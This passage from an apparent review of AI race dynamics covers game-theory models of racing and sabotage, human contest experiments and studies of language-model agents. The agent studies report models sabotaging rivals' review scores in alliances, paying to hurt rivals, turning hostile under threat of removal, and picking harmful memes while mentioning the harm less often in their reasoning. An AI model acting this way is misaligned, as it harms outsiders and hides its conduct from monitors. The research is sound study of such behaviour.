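((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns in a round when both hold back, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With the danger at 10, C has to exceed F by about 0.7 when p is 0.9 and by 6 when p is 0.5. A belief that AGI is close thus makes restraint harder to sustain. If the countries can instead respond to each other's past choices, the threat of permanent acceleration can support restraint, provided each can detect what the other is doing.

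### Which teams enter, and what a second prize does

The models so far fix the number of competitors in advance. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, let teams decide whether to enter, using an all-pay contest, in which losers also bear the cost of trying. A team's chance of success is

a × own investment/(b + total investment)

where a is the highest chance its technology allows and b measures the difficulty of the research. Each team tries to maximise this chance without expecting to lose money. If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs c, only the team with the highest value of a/c − b invests.

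For example, suppose two teams face the same difficulty of 10 and the same unit cost of 0.01, but a is 0.5 for the stronger team and 0.4 for the weaker one. Their coefficients are 40 and 30. The stronger team invests 40 and has a 40 per cent chance of success, and the weaker one could only lose money by entering. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of serious competitors will probably stay small. The result depends on the stronger team being willing to spend everything it expects to win. If that team wanted profit instead, it would invest only 8, and the weaker team would enter and invest 22.

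Naudé and Dimitri then add an intermediate prize for an AI that is advanced but not dominant. If this prize is worth a quarter of the main one and raises the first team's expected reward by a fifth, that team invests 50 instead of 40, and its chance of building AGI rises from 40 to about 42 per cent. An intermediate prize meant to calm the race can therefore speed it up. Naudé and Dimitri accept this and argue that it makes public control more urgent, although they hope the extra investment will also improve the quality of the research. They are inconsistent about whether the second prize would attract more teams, but in their equations still only the strongest team takes part.

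They also propose taxing unfriendly AGI heavily. In the example, an 80 per cent tax would stop the stronger team from investing. The government would have to measure how friendly the system was and still be able to collect the tax, which may be difficult if the system is as powerful as they fear.

### Slowing a competitor as a punishment

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model developers who can change each other's speed. A safe developer can punish an unsafe one by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. The sanction begins in the round after the unsafe act and also slows the developer that imposes it. A strong enough sanction can stop the target or destroy work it has already done.

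The model comes close to describing sabotage, but it lets only safe developers impose sanctions, and only in response to unsafe conduct. Han and colleagues remark that a developer may also interfere with a competitor for "nefarious" reasons, such as launching a cyber-attack to gain speed, but they leave this case out.

Sanctions help even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. In the earlier example, with unsafe developers 1.5 times as fast, safety displaced unsafe behaviour only when the risk of a setback exceeded 78 per cent. A sanction that removes half the unsafe developer's speed lowers this threshold to 67 per cent for developers who punish. Removing three-quarters lowers it to 56 per cent, and stopping the unsafe developer completely lowers it to 33 per cent, which eliminates the dilemma zone.

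The strongest sanction stops both the punisher and the unsafe developer, so neither reaches the prize. It works because an unsafe developer gains nothing by meeting a punisher, while punishers still do well when they meet each other. The improvement may not last, because once unsafe developers are rare, safe developers who never punish do as well as punishers. The non-punishers become common, and unsafe developers can then exploit them.

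Sanctions backfire when they slow the punisher only a little, slow the target a lot, and are aimed at conduct that wasn't very risky. The punisher can then overtake its target and take the whole prize. Such punishers spread even in the innovation zone, where the population would earn more by going fast, an outcome Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

The same calculation suggests that a sanction giving the prize to whoever imposes it would also attract developers who don't care about safety. They could accuse a rival of recklessness as an excuse to impose it. The model rules this out by assuming that punishers are always safe and always judge their rivals correctly.

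A safe developer can reward another by speeding it up, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Rewards lower the threshold only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, for example, the threshold falls from 78 to 44 per cent. With these values, rewards reduce unsafe behaviour more than sanctions do, but over most of the dilemma zone sanctions work at least as well. Rewards also encourage free-riding, because a safe developer does best by accepting help and giving none. Rewarders therefore stay rare, although they help other safe developers to spread.

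The main advantage of rewards is that they do no harm in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft and medical products. This advice again does not account for damage to outsiders. If that damage could be very large, slowing development too much may be a smaller mistake than slowing it too little.

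### Why the models disagree

The models differ on whether fear of disaster restrains a race, largely because they make different assumptions about who suffers. In the basic version of *To regulate or not*, the unsafe developer suffers the setback, so a high enough risk makes developers careful on their own. In the Chicago model, a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, and withdrawing gives it little protection. The RAND model makes a similar assumption once the rival has accelerated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma partly because they think racing makes opponents more likely to race, an effect that is missing when both sides choose once and at the same time.

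Armstrong and colleagues want teams to know less about each other's capabilities, while Abraham and colleagues want countries to know more about each other's conduct. These aims are partly compatible, since an inspector could in principle confirm that a developer was following safety rules without revealing how far it had got. This may be hard in practice because the size of a training run is evidence of both capabilities and conduct. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes its final stage less stable.

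The effect of income earned before the race ends also differs between models. In the RAND model, it supports restraint when cautious countries earn more of it, but Naudé and Dimitri's intermediate prize encourages racing because it rewards investment of any kind. To slow the race with such prizes, a government would have to make them conditional on safety.

### What sabotage would change

Abraham and colleagues list eleven assumptions that future work could alter, and sabotage is not among them. It would be easy to add because it would change x, the cautious country's chance of being first. If an accelerating country could also damage a cautious rival's programme, so that x fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the gain from accelerating alone would rise from 16 to 32. A loss of 30 from the danger would then no longer be enough to keep mutual restraint stable. If the cautious country could instead slow the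 accelerating one, x would rise and the gain from accelerating alone would shrink.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with known capabilities, sabotage's effect on safety depends on who attacks whom. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of 0.3. If the leader reduced the second team's capability by 0.2, and no third team was close, it could raise its safety to 0.5. But if the second team reduced the leader's capability by 0.2, the leader's safety would fall to 0.1. Leaders are usually the more attractive targets, so sabotage would probably make the winner less safe on average.

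Sabotage also complicates the advice to have fewer competitors. Merging ten developers into two would reduce corner-cutting in most of these models. But a team gains far more by slowing a rival when two equal teams are racing than when ten are, because no other competitor shares the benefit. Consolidation would therefore require better protection against attacks, and in the Chicago model developers would have to take the money for that protection from speed or safety.

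Delay could still make a race safer if safety improves with time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate. Danger begins when the more advanced firm passes the threshold. Two tied firms pause if they are only slightly past it and race if they are far past it, and racing remains possible even when safety progress is very fast. An attack that delayed both firms would give the threshold time to catch up. Delaying only the trailing firm would not change the danger unless the leader slowed down in response.

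## Experiments with people in contests and races

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so researchers seldom observe sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies of it outside sport. One exception is a survey by Drago and Garvey, who found that Australian employees helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. But refusing to help is a mild form of sabotage at most, and Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that employees had no financial reason to answer sensitive questions truthfully. Most of the evidence therefore comes from laboratories, where experimenters allow sabotage and record it, and from sport, where officials record it.

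### Sabotage and the size of the prize

Harbring and Irlenbusch tested Lazear's prediction that a larger prize spread produces more sabotage. They put 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt into groups of four, each with one employer and three workers. Each group played 30 rounds together. In each round the employer chose the total wages, either 300 or 600, and a spread between 0 and 192. Each worker then chose how much effort to make, which raised their own output, and how much to sabotage, which lowered the output of both other workers. Effort and sabotage both cost the worker money. Luck raised or lowered each worker's output by up to 60, and the worker with the highest output won the larger wage. Students earned an average of 19.40 euros for about two hours. The basic version avoided loaded words, so workers picked a "number A" and a "number B" instead of effort and sabotage.

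Sabotage rose with the spread, but only about half as fast as theory predicts. Each extra unit of spread added 0.041 units of sabotage, compared with a predicted 0.083, and 0.110 units of effort, compared with a predicted 0.292. If an employer widened the spread from 48 to 192, theory predicts 12 more units of sabotage and 42 more of effort from each worker, but the estimates imply about 6 and 16. Each unit of sabotage hurt two people, so the extra sabotage cancelled roughly three-quarters of the extra effort.

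In some earlier experiments, raising the winner's prize had also raised total wages, so it was unclear which caused the extra sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch could separate the two. Doubling total wages raised effort by about nine units and left sabotage unchanged. They suggest that workers wanted to repay a generous employer, and did so by working harder because that also improved their own chances of winning, whereas cutting sabotage would have reduced those chances.

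Workers also sabotaged each other when all three received the same wage and nobody could gain by it. In the basic version, sabotage averaged 5.7 units under equal wages and 11.0 when there was a prize. The comparison is rough because employers chose the wages, so groups with equal pay may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests some people will do a little damage for no reward, perhaps out of spite or boredom, and that narrowing the pay gap won't stop them.

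Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had 160 students do real work instead of choosing a number to represent their effort. The students addressed letters and put them in envelopes for 30 minutes. Each session had eight students, who earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some sessions, the best producer also received a $25 bonus. Afterwards, the students counted each other's envelopes and rated their quality. In some of the bonus sessions, these reports affected everyone's pay and helped decide who won, so a student could sabotage a rival by reporting too few envelopes or giving a low rating. A postal worker also counted and rated the envelopes, which gave an independent measure of the misreporting.

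| How students were paid | Envelopes completed | Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | Credited by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the envelope | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| With a bonus that rivals could not affect | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| With a bonus that rivals could affect | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised production by about one envelope per student, but only when rivals had no say in who won it. When rivals did have a say, students completed fewer envelopes than with no bonus. Students also credited each other with two fewer envelopes than the postal worker did. Nearly half of that gap also appeared when misreporting brought no benefit, which Carpenter and colleagues attribute to an emotional reaction to competing. They published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2010 and again concluded that contests increase effort only in the absence of such "office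 politics".

The fall in production looks like the discouragement effect from contest theory. Only 60 per cent of students in the sabotage sessions expected their rivals to count honestly, and after controlling for this expectation, Carpenter and colleagues no longer found lower output in those sessions. However, students reported their expectations at the end of the session, when some who had produced little may have been looking for an excuse.

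Misreporting was free, so a student who cared only about money would have reported zero envelopes for everyone else. About 3 per cent of reports were zero. The students therefore sabotaged more than honest people would, but much less than the theory predicts for purely selfish contestants.

Sabotage has also been studied in professional football, where the stakes are much larger. Spain's league raised the reward for a win from two points to three to encourage attacking play. *Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful* (Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, 2006) compared how teams played before and after the change, using the same teams' matches in a competition with unchanged rewards as a control. According to Harbring and Irlenbusch, the study treated forwards and shots on goal as signs of effort, and defenders and yellow cards as signs of sabotage. Signs of both effort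 and sabotage increased, but the number of goals did not. Teams also became more cautious once they were ahead.

Amegashie cites a second study of the Spanish league that also found more fouls after the change. These are probably the best data on how experienced competitors respond to a larger prize, and the only data in this section on organisations. But yellow cards and extra defenders are crude measures of sabotage. A yellow card may punish a tackle that was only clumsy, and an extra defender is a legitimate way to stop a rival from scoring.

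### Whom saboteurs attack

Theory suggests that saboteurs will usually target the strongest rival, and the envelope experiment supports this. Students systematically undercounted a rival's envelopes only when the bonus depended on their reports and the rival had completed more than they had. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that a rival who was four envelopes ahead would get credit for a lead of three. Quality was easier to understate because it was partly a matter of opinion, and students understated it even for rivals who had produced the same amount as they had. Ratings tended to be lower the further ahead the rival was.

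Amegashie describes a laboratory contest in which players of different ability could choose whom to sabotage. The most able players attacked each other more than they attacked weak players. He also describes a study of 1,422 fights at the Judo World Championships, where a 2009 rule change gave fighters less to lose by breaking up an opponent's attack in an unsporting way. Fighters did this much more often after the change, and the weaker fighter was more likely to do it than the stronger one. Each fight has only two people, so the study is evidence about who resorts to sabotage but not about whom a saboteur would pick from several rivals. It also shows that sabotage depends on what the saboteur has to lose as well as on the prize.

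The theory also predicts more sabotage when a contest is close. Racing officials make handicap races close by having better horses carry more weight. According to Amegashie, a study of 9,646 British races in 2010 found that interference, such as knocking into another horse or stealing another jockey's whip, was substantially more likely in handicaps. There were 2,564 allegations that year and 847 guilty verdicts. Some of the difference may be accidental, because evenly matched horses run closer together and have more chances to collide.

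### What reduced sabotage

When Harbring and Irlenbusch used instructions that explicitly referred to an employer, employees and "sabotage", average sabotage fell from 9.5 units to 7.1. Most of the reduction came under equal wages, where sabotage fell from 5.7 to 2.3. When there was a prize to win, it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, which could be due to chance. The researchers think the result may explain why company codes of conduct spend so much space on uncooperative behaviour. The breakdown suggests that such language works best on people who have little to gain from sabotage.

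Letting the groups talk had a larger effect. With a text chat that all four members could read, average sabotage fell to 4.4 and effort rose from 34.3 to 43.6. Much of the change came from agreements in which the employer paid high, equal wages and the workers produced more in return. Employers chose equal wages in 60 per cent of rounds with a chat and 29 per cent without one. Even when there was a prize, chat reduced sabotage from 11.0 units to 8.2.

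But the benefit of the chat disappeared in the last round, when players had no later rounds to protect. AI developers would be in a similar position if they expected a milestone to settle the race. The agreements also depended on an employer who could change the prize, and an AI race mostly lacks anyone in that role.

Employers also learned to be careful with prizes, offering unequal wages only 59 per cent of the time in the basic version, compared with about 85 per cent in a version without sabotage. Who sets the prizes may also matter. According to Amegashie's summary of Harbring and Irlenbusch (2005), *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection*, contestants sabotaged more when a fellow participant had chosen the prizes than when the experimenters had fixed them.

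Amegashie also reports that players sabotaged less when the experimenters revealed who was responsible, even though there was no fine. He likens the exposure to a social penalty. Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) found that people in fixed pairs chose sabotage less often than people who met a new rival each time, but did more of it when they chose it. This may be because most pairs avoided sabotage while a few retaliated against each other repeatedly.

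### A race between safe and unsafe development

All these contests let people damage each other, and none involved a dangerous technology. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested corner-cutting instead, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They adapted the step-by-step race from *To regulate or not* and recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, which ran in stages between June 2024 and July 2025. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

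The experimenters paired participants at random and asked each to play a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and risk. Each round, two safe players earned 1 each, two unsafe players earned 2 each, and when the choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending. The player with more steps won 100, and tied players got 50 each.

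A winning or tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all the player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, a player who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds would face a 20 per cent risk. A losing player faced no such risk.

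The table gives the payoffs in a race of nine rounds, the expected length, for two players who each stick to one choice throughout. The figures are calculated from the rules and are not experimental results. With a 60 per cent maximum, for instance, a lone unsafe player wins 100 and earns 9 × 2.4, for a total of 121.6, but keeps it only 40 per cent of the time, so the expected payoff is 48.6.

| Maximum risk | Both safe, each gets | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe, each gets |
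|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10 per cent, a player earns more by being unsafe whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60 per cent, a player does best by matching the rival, earning 59 rather than 48.6 against a safe rival and 27.2 rather than 5.4 against an unsafe one. Both players would prefer that both play safe, but each needs to trust the other to play safe. The same is true at 90 per cent, although a player then gains very little by matching an unsafe rival.

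Players who can change their choice between rounds can do better. Suppose one player chooses Unsafe once and Safe in the other eight rounds, while the rival always plays Safe. The first player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 before accounting for risk. If the maximum risk is 60 per cent, one unsafe round in nine carries a risk of 6.7 per cent, so the expected payoff is 103, far more than the 59 from staying safe. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that playing Safe regardless of the rival is not a stable strategy at any of the three risk levels, so a safe player has to be ready to retaliate.

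With a 90 per cent maximum, a player can earn more by losing than by winning. A player who starts safely and then copies an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind until the end. The copier collects 0.6 in the first round and 2 in each of the other eight, for a total of 16.6, and can't suffer a setback. The winner can expect 11.8. In the Chicago model, by contrast, a catastrophe also hits the losers.

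### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent maximum risk. Their willingness to take risks, measured earlier by which of six gambles they chose, did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

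The payoff table may explain the first result. For players who stick to one choice, raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent makes unsafe play much less rewarding but never changes which choice is better.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. These players chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups, 64 per cent of the time. One chart caption states the opposite, but the summary statistics and regressions both point the same way as this result. The difference was statistically significant when they compared players' averages, but not when they also accounted for the course of the race and the players' backgrounds. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group.

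They then looked for patterns they had not predicted, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The table gives results from their fullest analysis. A positive coefficient means that an unsafe move was more likely. A coefficient smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Predictor of an unsafe move | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 | 0.192 |
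| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 | 0.149 |
| Player's own first move was unsafe | 0.217 | 0.116 |
| Player's own last move was unsafe | −0.193 | 0.192 |
| Maximum risk of 60%, compared with 10% | −0.132 | 0.180 |
| Maximum risk of 90%, compared with 10% | −0.191 | 0.155 |

The coefficients measure changes in log-odds. For example, if a player who was safe last round would have a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe after a safe move by the rival, that chance would be about 65 per cent after an unsafe one. The association with the rival's last move was the clearest of the exploratory results, but it depends somewhat on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance a type of analysis that allows some pairs to be generally less safe than others. In that type of analysis, the coefficient for the rival's last move was 0.282 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

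The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 means that players who were behind were more likely to make an unsafe move than players who were ahead, but it applies only when both had just played Safe. It is barely significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the coefficient rises by 0.466 to about +0.17, so players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. A simpler analysis that estimates one effect of position for all situations finds no clear tendency for players who are behind to take more risks.

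People who began with an unsafe move tended to keep playing less safely, though this result also falls just short of statistical significance in the fullest analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these figures isolates cause and effect, since each move depends on everything that happened before it. Together, the predictors explain only a small part of people's choices.

They conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but every participant in their experiment raced for the same prize against the same number of rivals. Without a group that developed technology alone, or for a smaller prize, the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play the race caused. People might have chosen Unsafe even without a rival, because it paid more in every round. The experiment gives some support to monitoring. If people play Unsafe partly because a rival did, preventing the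 first unsafe move, or proving that it never happened, could prevent several later ones.

The game also differs greatly from AI development. The prize of 100 was worth £2, on top of a fixed £2 for taking part. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to weigh winning against harm to the rival or the public. Players could not interfere with each other. A player two steps behind with one round left could not catch up, because an unsafe move gained at most half a step on the rival. A real developer in that position might consider sabotage, but the experiment provides no evidence on how many people would.

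## Experiments with AI agents in competition

Researchers can have AI models play games designed for people by describing the game in a prompt and asking the model to choose a move. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave models a two-player race that Fernández Domingos and Han, who also worked on the new study, had run with human participants. In the race, unsafe development is faster, but the winner can lose everything because of it.

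### Models in the AI-race game

Seven models each played 30 races against copies of themselves, at the same three levels of maximum risk that the human players faced. The table gives the share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

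People varied much more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort 760 records of play, 340 of them human, into groups with similar opening rounds. It found eleven groups. People appeared in all of them, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three groups and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. GPT-5.4-nano was less predictable, and about half of its records fitted no group. The overall difference is hardly surprising, since each human record came from a different person, while a model's 60 records all came from the same model. The similarity between copies could still matter in a real race, because companies that relied on the same model might all take the same risks at the same time.

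Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time on average, but it did so on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and on almost none when the risk was high. For players who stick to one choice, this matches the option with the higher expected payoff, provided that the model expected its rival to play safe at high risk too. The Gemini models also chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but their rates fell less sharply. Gemini-3-Flash went from 100 per cent Unsafe at the lowest risk to 54 per cent at the highest. GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 per cent at every risk level. It would have earned more by being unsafe at the lowest risk, so its caution may have had little to do with the danger.

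People tended to copy a rival's unsafe moves. To test whether models did the same, Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, although GPT-5.4-nano's average was the closest to the human average.

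The evidence on whether falling behind makes agents take more risks is again weak. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. But when the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. Pham and colleagues point out that unsafe moves also put players in the lead, so the leaders in those games may have been the players that were already taking more risks.

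A model can choose sensible-looking moves without being able to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time and always found the payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22.2 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs only 16.7 per cent. Checking only whether the model knew the rules would have missed these failures. Larger models might do much better.

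### Reviewers who can mark down their rivals

Unlike the race game, the contest simulated in *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets players harm each other. It is set at a scientific conference where every participant is both an author and a reviewer, so reviewers score papers that compete with their own. Similarly, the students who counted each other's envelopes were assessing their competitors' work.

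In the version with language models, 50 agents play for ten rounds. Four reviewers score each paper on a scale of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and the conference accepts the 27 per cent of papers with the highest average scores. In games that allow sabotage, a reviewer can score a rival's paper honestly or two steps lower, so an honest 8 becomes a 5. The simulation audits each false score with a probability of 1 per cent, and a reviewer who is caught cannot submit papers for two rounds. Some games also include two "rings", informal alliances of five agents who may give each other's papers the top score.

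Sabotage brings a lone reviewer very little. Knocking a rival's paper off the accepted list opens up one place, but any of the rejected papers may get it. Suppose 20 rejected papers are equally likely to move up and one of them is the saboteur's. The saboteur then gains only a 5 per cent chance of an acceptance. Most of the benefit goes to other authors, which is the dilution that Konrad described in lobbying. Now suppose the saboteur belongs to a ring of five, each with one paper among the 20, and values the other members' acceptances as much as its own. The same act is now worth a 25 per cent chance of an acceptance, with the same risk of an audit. In general, a ring multiplies the gain from each successful act of sabotage by the number of its members.

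Li and colleagues ran each version five times with each of two models. The table gives the share of opportunities for sabotage that reviewers took in games with rings.

| Model and rules | Reviewers outside rings | Ring members |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, same submission limit for everyone | 12% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, limit depends on past scores | 20% | 80% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, same submission limit for everyone | 13% | 30% |
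| Qwen3.7-Flash, limit depends on past scores | 11% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, same limit, members told to count only their own papers | 12% | 39% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, same limit, members told to count only their own papers | 15% | 26% |

The most striking gap, 75 to 80 per cent against 12 to 20 per cent, appeared only with DeepSeek. Qwen's ring members also sabotaged outsiders more often than other reviewers did, but they did so in only about a third of the cases where they could have.

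The ring's shared goal explains part of the gap, because the instructions in the first four rows told members to maximise the whole ring's acceptances. In the last two rows, members did not have this goal, yet 44 per cent of DeepSeek's gap and 71 per cent of Qwen's remained. A program that calculated the best payoff under the same instruction showed no such effect. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias towards one's own group, which earlier studies had found in language models. Alternatively, a model told it belongs to an alliance may take this as a hint about how the experimenter expects it to behave. Either explanation would be relevant to a company that told a team of agents to help it beat a competitor, because those agents would be in a similar position to the ring's members.

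The models responded less consistently to the size of the stakes. Sabotage should become more attractive when an author's submission limit depends on past scores, because a low score then also reduces how much the victim can submit later. In larger simulations with payoff-calculating agents, Li and colleagues found that this rule raised sabotage from 10 to 61 per cent of opportunities. Outside the rings, DeepSeek's rate rose from 12 to 20 per cent, while Qwen's fell slightly. Contest theory assumes that competitors notice and respond to such changes, but DeepSeek did so only weakly and Qwen not at all.

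Allowing sabotage unexpectedly raised the total true value of the papers the conference accepted by about 8 per cent in DeepSeek's games with equal submission limits. This may be because authors less often chose to submit nothing when sabotage was allowed.

### Giving up points to hold a rival back

A reviewer in the conference game loses nothing by marking down a rival unless an audit catches it. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, made models pay to hold a rival back. Eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4-Maverick, chose among four options that gave or took points from themselves and another model. The study used three sets of payoffs, with 896 conversations for each. This is one of them, with the lead added:

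| Option | Points for the model | Points for its rival | Lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

Choosing A earns a model the most points, while choosing D gives it the largest lead by taking six points from it and thirteen from its rival. Each model chose once without any information about the competition, again after being told whether it was ahead or behind, and a third time after being told the rival's choice, which the experimenters had made up.

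With these payoffs, Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that imposed heavy losses on its rival, even when this lowered its own score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B. In one conversation, a Qwen model started with a cooperative choice, but after its rival made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to lower the rival's score. That looks like retaliation, which most of the contest models leave out.

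Ramamoorthy and colleagues interpret such choices as signs of something like envy. But the prompts described an evaluation and included whether the model was ahead or behind, so a model could reasonably conclude that the aim was to win. D is the sensible choice in a contest, so envy isn't needed to explain it. Distinguishing envy from trying to win would require a version of the experiment in which the model clearly gained nothing from being ahead.

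The study describes one of its measures as self-interest, but the formula gives a higher score when a model gives up more of its own points. It also calls Mistral-Small cooperative and suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ethical explanations may hide a competitive aim, although both models consistently chose B under another payoff set. The models' choices are better evidence than the personalities the study assigns to them.

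### Hostile language and a fair judge

Competition can also change how models talk to each other. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had four models (Gemini-2.5-Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4) discuss a task over several rounds. In the ordinary version, they simply debated. In the competitive version, they were told in the prompt that only one could win and that the loser would "be removed from the platform", although completing the task was still their first priority. A third version added a fair judge, another model that commented after each round on the correctness, clarity and novelty of every answer.

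A language model then rated the answers for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and personal attacks. The table combines these ratings into one score for hostile or self-promoting conduct. Quality is the share of correct answers on the factual questions and a factual accuracy score from 0 to 1 on the other tasks.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Competition | Competition with a fair judge |
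|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: conduct | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Factual questions: quality | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research questions: conduct | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research questions: quality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays: conduct | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasive essays: quality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Conduct worsened most on the research questions and essays, which had no single right answer to settle the argument. The judge improved conduct on all three tasks but halved the share of correct answers to the factual questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the models agree too soon and discouraged the guesses that hard searches require. A biased judge that praised its favourites whatever they wrote led to more flattery.

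Most of the bad conduct was boasting, which is not sabotage. The closest thing to sabotage appeared in a version where the models voted on whose proposal was worst. The votes seem to have depended mainly on quality, but as the models eliminated each other over successive rounds, those remaining more often criticised opponents to save themselves. Even then, they argued for a rival's removal but had no means of damaging its work.

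### Harmful choices under the threat of removal

The competitive prompt in the debates introduced both a rival and a threat of removal, so either could have caused the change. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested the threat separately. Models acted as investors on a simulated social network. In each round, a model read about a real news event, picked one of several memes about it and chose a community to post it in. Popular posts earned points called karma. Some memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or presented false claims about a public figure as fact. These memes harmed people outside the competition, so posting them resembles corner-cutting more than sabotage.

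Ten models first played alone under ordinary conditions. They then played under a prompt that set a higher karma target, threatened removal for missing it, described a run of losses and blamed the model for them. All ten picked harmful memes more often under this prompt, by an average of 15 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate, for example, rose from 39 to 61 per cent.

Sakib and colleagues then added the parts of the prompt one at a time for three of the models. A higher target alone raised harmful choices by 9 points on average, and a higher target with the threat of removal raised them by 29. Adding the history of losses reduced the increase to 14 points, and the full prompt produced an increase of 18. It is not clear why a harsher prompt should have a weaker effect. The large jump when removal was introduced fits the idea that a worse outcome for losers strengthens the incentive. But these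 models had to reach a fixed target rather than beat a competitor, so they had no reason to harm one.

The models also disclosed less about what they were doing. When GPT-5.1 picked a harmful meme, its stated reasoning mentioned a harm or risk every time under ordinary conditions, but only 43 per cent of the time under the threatening prompt. Anyone monitoring the agents by reading their explanations would therefore have had the least warning when harmful choices were most common.

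Finally, all ten models played in a tournament in which they could see each other's karma. The three models that made the fewest harmful choices, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took the first three places. They made harmful choices in 22 to 23 per cent of rounds, while the two Gemma models that came last did so in 88 and 92 per cent. However, Mistral Large came fourth with 50 per cent, ahead of two models with 29 per cent.

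This is weak evidence that good conduct wins contests, because the rules put harmful memes at a disadvantage. They often had the highest basic reward, but the network removed 30 per cent of them, and for every event they earned less on average than the best harmless option. The prompt warned the models about removals but didn't give them the reward figures. Nine of the ten models would have earned more by replacing their harmful choices with good harmless ones. The tournament therefore shows models misjudging which memes would earn more. If harmful memes had earned more, the same choices could have put the Gemma models at the top.

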